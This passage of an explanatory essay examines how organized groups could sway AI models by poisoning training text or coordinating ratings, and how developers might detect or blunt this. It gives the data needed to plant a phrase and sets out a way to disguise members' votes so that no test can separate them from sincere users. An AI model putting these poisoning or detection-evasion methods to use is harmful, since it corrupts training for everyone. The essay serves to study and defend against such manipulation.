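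The follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, also shows when groups add to one another's effect. Suppose four groups each control 0.25% of the data. If they plant the same rare phrase with the same label, they count as one collective of 1%, which had a 90% guarantee in the table above. If they plant four unrelated phrases of the same rarity, each has a guarantee of only about 60%. If they attach different labels to the same phrase, their efforts cancel out and none has a guarantee.

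In simulations with four groups that together controlled 40% of the records, the average guarantee was 97% when groups of similar size agreed on a label. It fell almost to zero when each group wanted a different label. The team also trained classifiers on altered US census data. Success was at least as high as the guarantee in all 30 test set-ups, although in nine of them the guarantee was too weak to be informative.

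Teaching a model a new association is easier than removing an old one, because a group can choose a rare feature for the new association but has to overcome all the honest data that support the old one. Political groups often need to change existing associations, and sometimes they also face organized opposition. On a subject such as the minimum wage, two equally large and active camps could leave the overall balance of the text unchanged.

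### Comparing the numbers

OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, so 1% would be 12 million people. That is about 260 times the membership of r/poisonai and 75 times the audience of the Telegram channel that asked its subscribers to vote against a note on X. The closest precedent for action on that scale came in January 2021, when millions of people left WhatsApp. But they only had to switch to another app, which also gave them something they wanted.

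How much this gap matters depends on the goal. The table shows how much text each member would have to write if everyone took part, using the earlier examples:

| Goal | Total text | Per member of a group of 46,000 | Per member of a group of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a nonsense phrase with 250 documents | 420,000 tokens | 9 tokens | less than 1 token |
| Supply 10% of the text on a subject with a billion honest tokens | 110 million tokens | 2,400 tokens | 9 tokens |
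| Match the honest text on that subject | 1 billion tokens | 22,000 tokens | 83 tokens |
| Reverse a 55–45 split on a subject that fills a fifth of a ten-trillion-token corpus | 200 billion tokens | 4.3 million tokens | 17,000 tokens |

r/poisonai already has far more members than the first goal requires, and a few committed people could achieve it. The second goal would take about 1,800 words from every member, which is possible but unlikely, since most people who follow a forum rarely write in it. If only 1% of them wrote, each would have to produce about 180,000 words, roughly the length of two novels. If developers' filters discarded 96% of the text, as Graf and colleagues found for planted comments, members would have to write 25 times as much.

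A group of 46,000 people writing by hand could not reach the last goal. They could use a chatbot, but Reddit says it bans AI-generated posts that deliberately mislead people about real events. Reddit also told Gray that it had expanded its use of AI to detect coordinated fake behaviour and had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Twelve million people could write the text themselves if each wrote about 12,500 words.

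Ratings require less effort, and the same group could supply a larger share of them. The 46,000 members of r/poisonai would make up 0.004% of OpenAI's weekly users. But if they used ChatGPT as much as everyone else and rated every answer, while other users rated one in a thousand, they would supply nearly 4% of all ratings. If the others rated one in a hundred, the share would be 0.4%. To have much influence on ChatGPT's answers about a particular subject, they would also have to keep asking about it and agree on which answers to rate highly.

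## Can political mass action be told apart from sincere opinion?

If members of a collective vote exactly as sincere supporters of the same cause would, no test of their votes can identify them. Real campaigns usually leave other traces, such as bursts of activity or copied wording, which researchers have used to find coordinated groups on social media. But people can coordinate and still mean what they say. A detector that looks accurate can flag more sincere users than participants. Most of those sincere users will share the collective's view, so removing them can push a model away from that view.

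### The limit on any test

Suppose a test reads a user's voting record and decides whether to flag the user as a member of a collective. It can wrongly flag a sincere user or miss a member. Let P be the distribution of records among sincere users, Q the distribution among members, and A the set of records that the test flags. The test then flags sincere users at the rate P(A) and misses members at the rate 1 − Q(A). The difference Q(A) − P(A) can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions, so

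P(A) + (1 − Q(A)) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) uses this inequality to work out when anyone could detect coordinated accounts on social media. The inequality holds for every possible test, however much computing power the developer has. It also means the share of sincere users a test flags is at least the share of members it catches minus the total variation distance.

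Members of a coordinated campaign are easy to distinguish from the average user but harder to distinguish from sincere supporters of the same cause. A test that only separates members from the average user will also flag many sincere people who share their politics.

Suppose sincere supporters reject a certain kind of answer 80% of the time, and members of an organized collective reject it every time. After one vote, the total variation distance between the two groups is 0.2, so any test's false positive and false negative rates add up to at least 80%. After 20 votes, a test that flags unbroken rejection catches every member and flags only 1.2% of sincere supporters. But the organizers can tell members to reject each answer with 80% probability. The distance is then zero for records of any length, and a test that catches 90% of members also flags 90% of sincere supporters. This disguise reduces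 the collective's influence, because 20 votes from a member now average 16 rejections and four approvals, for a net effect of 12 rejections instead of 20.

If each member votes independently in this way, comparing users with one another doesn't help, because the whole set of records looks as if it came from a larger group of sincere supporters. The developer still faces the uncertainty described by the contamination model.

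An organizer can ask members who sincerely hold a view to rate more answers than they normally would. Their votes will all be honest, but the raters as a group will become less representative of all users. Even a developer who knew what every member believed would find no false votes to delete.

### Traces outside the votes

Most campaigns are less careful than this. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) lists the traces researchers look for on social media: identical text, similar posting times, and many accounts promoting the same hashtags, links or users. Effective campaigns can be technically simple, and copying templates remains one of the most persistent tactics.

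Developers can look for signs of coordination in the conversation attached to a thumbs-down. If an organizer gives thousands of members the same question to ask a chatbot, the developer will receive thousands of nearly identical prompts. Asking members to use their own words avoids this but makes it harder to steer the chatbot towards the answer they want to reward. Votes may also cluster in the hours after the organizer asks for them. The organizer can spread them over a month, but more members will then forget to vote.

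A sudden change in a user's habits is another possible sign of a campaign. Someone who has rated two answers in a year and then rates 50 about a border dispute in one evening may have joined one. But a war breaking out on that border would have the same effect on people with family there, so the change alone doesn't show why the user began rating more.

Public appeals to join a campaign are probably the most useful trace, because they give the developer a date and a target. Suppose answers on a subject normally get 20,000 thumbs-down votes a week, and get 35,000 in the week after an appeal. The appeal probably produced about 15,000 of those votes. The developer can't tell which ones, and some of the new voters may have learned of the answers from the appeal and sincerely disliked them. But the increase gives a rough estimate of the coordinated share, which many robust training methods need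 as an input. The estimate fails if a major news event happened in the same week.

Punishing people for openly calling for mass action could hide the evidence that it was coordinated. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) studied raids, in which users of the forum 4chan flooded YouTube videos with hateful comments. Users could be banned for openly calling for a raid, so the researchers couldn't simply search for such calls. Instead, they looked for videos where commenting rose and fell in step with activity in the 4chan thread that linked to the video.

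### How well detectors find known campaigns

Iannucci and colleagues turned timing into a formal test. For two accounts that acted on the same item, such as a link or hashtag, they calculated the probability p that independent accounts would act so close together. The score −ln p averages 1 for independent pairs. The signal strength, μ, is how far the average score within a coordinated group exceeds 1. For a group of k accounts among n, every test has error rates that add up to at least 34% if μ is below roughly

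min(√(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1)), √2 × n/k²).

For 100,000 accounts, this gives:

| Coordinated accounts | Signal below which every test is this unreliable | Signal at which known fast methods start to work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

In theory, a large collective is much easier to detect than a small one because it contains far more pairs, but in practice the developer must also know precisely how independent people behave. Iannucci and colleagues tried four definitions of chance. Under three of them, accounts that belonged to no campaign had a typical signal of 0.005 to 0.055, well above the 0.0014 in the last row. Strangers may post at the same moment because they live in the same time zone or a story has just broken. The fourth definition allowed for the popularity of each item, but it attributed so much to chance that no signal remained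 in half of the datasets.

The team tested the method on 26 known information operations (organized attempts to manipulate public debate). It measured accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign) and recall (the share of the campaign's accounts that the method finds). The best version reached a median of 0.40 across all campaigns and types of action, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. For reposts alone, it reached 0.62. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers gave it the number of campaign accounts to look for.

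A tightly connected cluster was poor evidence of a campaign. Under one definition of chance, 51 datasets counted as theoretically impossible to solve. The search still found a cluster denser than chance in 47 of them, but its median F1 score was zero. Iannucci and colleagues also cite a study of supposed cooperation between different states' campaigns. The statistical evidence for cooperation disappeared once researchers added ordinary accounts for comparison.

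Combining M independent, equally strong traces should reduce the signal needed in each by a factor of √M, so four traces would halve it. The team gained much less than this from combining seven types of action, because most pairs of accounts overlapped in only one or two types, and different parts of each campaign used different types. When the team pooled all seven, campaign accounts typically made up only 4% to 22% of the accounts flagged.

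Detectors are also less accurate on campaigns they weren't trained on. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier on ten state-linked Twitter campaigns and four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, British MPs, academic security researchers and randomly chosen users. The classifier used patterns such as how many accounts posted the same link within a minute. Its F1 score was 0.98 on later activity from campaigns in its training data, but at best 0.71 on new campaigns and communities. It still recognized 88% of campaign activity, but 40% of what it flagged was legitimate.

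### Tests on real people

Neither study tested a grassroots political movement. The 26 campaigns were already suspicious enough for someone to have labelled them, and Iannucci and colleagues warn that better-hidden operations may be missing from such data. Vargas and colleagues included real people, but only as examples of legitimate behaviour, and parliamentarians and security researchers are a poor substitute for thousands of strangers answering a call on a forum.

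The studies of raids come closer, because the raiders were forum users acting together rather than accounts run by one operator. *You Know What to Do* (2018) compared 428 raided YouTube videos with about 15,000 others to predict which videos 4chan users would target. Its predictions had an AUC of 94%, so they would rank a randomly chosen raided video above a randomly chosen ordinary one 94% of the time. *TUBERAIDER* (Saeed, Papadamou and colleagues, 2023) looked for peaks in a video's comments and traced raids to 4chan, the Reddit forum r/The_Donald or a group of 16 "incel" forums with over 75% accuracy.

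These systems identify the target of a raid or the community behind it, but not the individual commenters who took part. A developer would need to identify individual participants to delete only their votes. Hateful comments are also much easier to recognize than thumbs-down votes on an answer about taxation. Still, the results suggest that a developer could learn which subjects a collective is targeting, especially by watching the forum where members organize.

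Even a perfect detector of coordination wouldn't show whether a group's members are sincere. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) cites fan communities and grassroots initiatives as examples of coordinated groups that are harmless and authentic. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic, or harmless from harmful.

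Facebook has expanded its rules to cover coordinated harm by real users. According to *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018 and in 2019 defined it as deception in which fake accounts are central. That definition didn't cover real people, so in 2021 Facebook added "coordinated social harm", a category for networks of mainly authentic users who organize to break the platform's rules systematically and cause harm.

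A chatbot company could likewise ban organized voting whatever the voters' motives. It would then have to decide whether a patients' charity that asks its members to report bad medical answers is breaking the rule. If the company exempts the charity because the complaints are correct, it is judging the content of the votes, which is possible for medical questions but much harder for questions about the minimum wage.

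### When most flagged users are sincere

Even a detector with a low error rate makes many mistakes when participants are rare. Suppose 100 million people rate a chatbot's answers and 500,000 of them, or one in 200, belong to a collective. A detector catches 90% of participants and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It then flags

0.9 × 500,000 = 450,000 participants

and

0.01 × 99,500,000 = 995,000 sincere users.

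That makes about 1.45 million people, of whom 69% are sincere. The proportion depends mainly on how often the detector wrongly flags sincere users:

| Sincere users wrongly flagged | Number of people | Share of all flagged users who are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,975,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 995,000 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 99,500 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 9,950 | 2% |

To be right about most of the people it flags, the detector must wrongly flag fewer than about 0.45% of sincere users. Vargas and colleagues saw a similar effect. The share of flagged activity that came from campaigns fell from 60% when campaigns made up a quarter of the groups in the test to 28% when they made up a tenth, although the classifier had also learned from fewer campaigns in the second case.

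Requiring two tests to agree protects sincere users less if both tests tend to wrongly flag the same people. If each test catches 90% of participants, wrongly flags 1% of sincere users and makes its mistakes independently, both tests will flag 81% of participants and only 0.01% of sincere users. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because someone who sincerely shares the collective's view, follows the same news and votes often may fail both tests for the same reasons.

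### Why the errors fall on one side

A detector trained to recognize members of a campaign learns whatever they have in common, including their opinions. Removing the direction of each vote from the data doesn't solve this, because people who share an opinion also read the same sources, repeat the same slogans and react to the same events.

Vargas and colleagues found examples of this among legislators. Around the State of the Union address and the president's declaration of a national emergency, both in February 2019, their classifier mistook members of Congress for a disinformation campaign. It made the same mistake about British MPs around Remembrance Sunday. These events accounted for three of the ten days with the most frequent errors. The researchers couldn't link the other seven to any event, so politics explains only some of the errors. Both groups of legislators also showed more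 coordination than the academics or random users in the study.

The testing limit shows how much damage such errors can do. Suppose two million sincere users vote on whether a chatbot should favour a higher minimum wage, and they split evenly. All 500,000 members of the collective vote in favour, which raises support from 50% to 60%. The developer then removes everyone flagged by a detector that catches 90% of the members. How many sincere supporters it must also remove depends on how different their records are from the members' records:

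| Total variation distance between members and sincere supporters | Sincere supporters removed, at minimum | Support after removal, if no opponents are removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 31% |
| 0 | 90% | 13% |

At a distance of 0.5, removing the flagged users distorts the result slightly more than the collective did, and in the opposite direction. In every row, the detector could have a false-flag rate of 1% across all 100 million users, because even 900,000 mistakes on one side of one subject would fit within the total of 995,000. A developer that checked only the overall false-flag rate would miss the distortion.

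A developer could check the error rate separately for each political camp. That would require knowing or estimating users' politics, and keeping such a record creates a privacy risk. The developer would also need a group of supporters it knows to be sincere, identified for example by votes they cast before the campaign began. A collective could also exploit the errors by openly campaigning for a cause its members oppose, and a careless developer might then remove that cause's real supporters along with them.

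### Covert campaigns inside genuine debates

Real campaigns can mix sincere opinion with coordinated action, although the discussion so far has treated each user as either sincere or part of the collective. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose operators posed as Americans on social media. The operators used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centers for higher household electricity bills, and posted them on X with links to real news stories.

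Many Americans already opposed data centers. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* cites a Gallup poll in which more people opposed a nearby data center than a nearby nuclear power plant. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told CyberScoop that the campaign had joined "a genuine and pre-existing domestic debate". CyberScoop also pointed out that OpenAI isn't neutral, because it has sought funding for its own data centers, but that OpenAI's report doesn't attribute the opposition to foreign propaganda.

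The evidence that exposed the operators came from how they used ChatGPT, not from the opinions they posted. They wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for comments in English, hid their location with VPNs, and had ChatGPT edit work reports that described how to avoid detection by social media platforms. OpenAI could see this because the operators were its customers. A developer that found only the finished comments in a web crawl would see a common complaint about electricity prices.

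A filter that removed this complaint would therefore mostly remove text written by real Americans. Leaving the covert posts in the training data would probably do less harm in this case, since most attracted little or no attention and they must be a tiny part of the text on the subject. That could change if a foreign government produced much more text than the residents did.

In a case from October 2026, some participants didn't know they were part of a campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operatives set up a fake research organization, the Social Research Center, and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. OpenAI found that these employees apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". Much of what the center published was their original research. OpenAI's *Disrupting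 AI-enabled “false front” operations* names the campaign "Dark Clark". Its operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

Judging the employees' sincerity would reveal nothing wrong, because they worked in good faith. The deception was about who had hired them and why. It makes more sense for a developer choosing training data to check the documents than the people, since the research may still be accurate and useful, and a forged document is false whatever its author believed.

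An Iranian campaign in the same report relied on editors instead. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than those spread through fake accounts. Such articles could also influence training more than comments would, because some developers give more weight to sources they trust.

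A political collective could have the same structure, with organizers who hide their real aim and thousands of followers who believe in the public one. Exposing the organizers would provide a good reason to ban them, but it wouldn't show that the followers' votes were insincere.

### Measures that need no verdict on intent

A developer can limit any group's influence on a model without deciding who is sincere. One way is to cap each person's influence. If only one rating per person counts, a very active group's share of the ratings falls to its share of users.

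A general cap on votes does less to protect a single subject, because the collective's members can use all their votes on it. If everyone may cast ten votes a month, 500,000 members can cast five million votes on the minimum wage, while most other users spread theirs across many subjects. Counting each person once per subject works better. In the example with two million sincere voters, it limits the collective to 20% of the votes on the minimum wage. No cap can reduce that share further unless the developer finds more people to vote.

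Differential privacy limits the influence of each training example, not each person, and reduces accuracy somewhat. Solanki and colleagues cite evidence that this loss of accuracy can be greater for minority groups, so a method that ignores intent can still affect some users more than others. They point out that a collective may want some of this protection, because it makes members harder to identify. They found no specific evidence that companies use privacy as a defence against collective action.

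Delaying updates mainly weakens short campaigns. Suppose a collective supplies 20% of the votes on a subject for one week and then stops. If the developer waits and trains on 12 weeks of votes instead of that week alone, the collective's share falls to about 2%. But a campaign that continues for all 12 weeks keeps its 20% share. A delay also gives the developer time to notice a public appeal, and gives members fewer chances to see what worked and adjust. It would do the most harm to products that depend on fast learning, such as Cursor's coding model.

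Before releasing an update, the developer can also test whether the model's political opinions have shifted by asking the old and new versions the same questions many times and comparing how often each version takes each side. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% on one question, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about 1,600 answers from each version. If it tests 1,000 questions this way, it should expect about 50 false alarms even if nothing has changed. To make even one false alarm unlikely while keeping the same chance of detection, it needs about 4,800 answers per question from each version.

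Slow changes are harder to catch. A shift of one percentage point takes about 25 times as many answers to detect as a shift of five. A persistent campaign could therefore move the model a little with each update without failing any test. The developer can guard against this by comparing each new version with a fixed version from a year earlier as well. These tests still miss backdoors and any subject that nobody thought to include.

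If a distorted model has already reached users, the developer can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It can then retrain without the votes from the suspicious period. Retraining this way requires a date on each vote but no record of who cast it. Poisoned public text is a bigger problem, because every saved version may already be affected, and repeating pretraining could take months.

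| Measure | Against a one-week campaign | Against a campaign that never stops | Cost to sincere users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person per subject | Removes the advantage of voting often | Same | The most active users lose influence |
| Training on 12 weeks of votes | Cuts a 20% share to 2% | No effect | Real changes of opinion reach the model later |
| Opinion tests before release | Find large shifts on tested subjects | Find slow shifts only by comparison with an old version | Sincere shifts may be held back too |
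| Rollback | Restores the earlier answers | Works until the next update | Users lose other improvements |

Caps and delays can run automatically, but someone has to decide what to do when an opinion test shows a shift in the model's answers. Rejecting every shift would preserve whatever slant the old model had and block changes that most users want, for example after a war has changed public opinion about a border dispute. The developer could instead show the disputed answers to a randomly chosen panel of users and keep the shift if the panel supports it. A small collective would have few members on such a panel.
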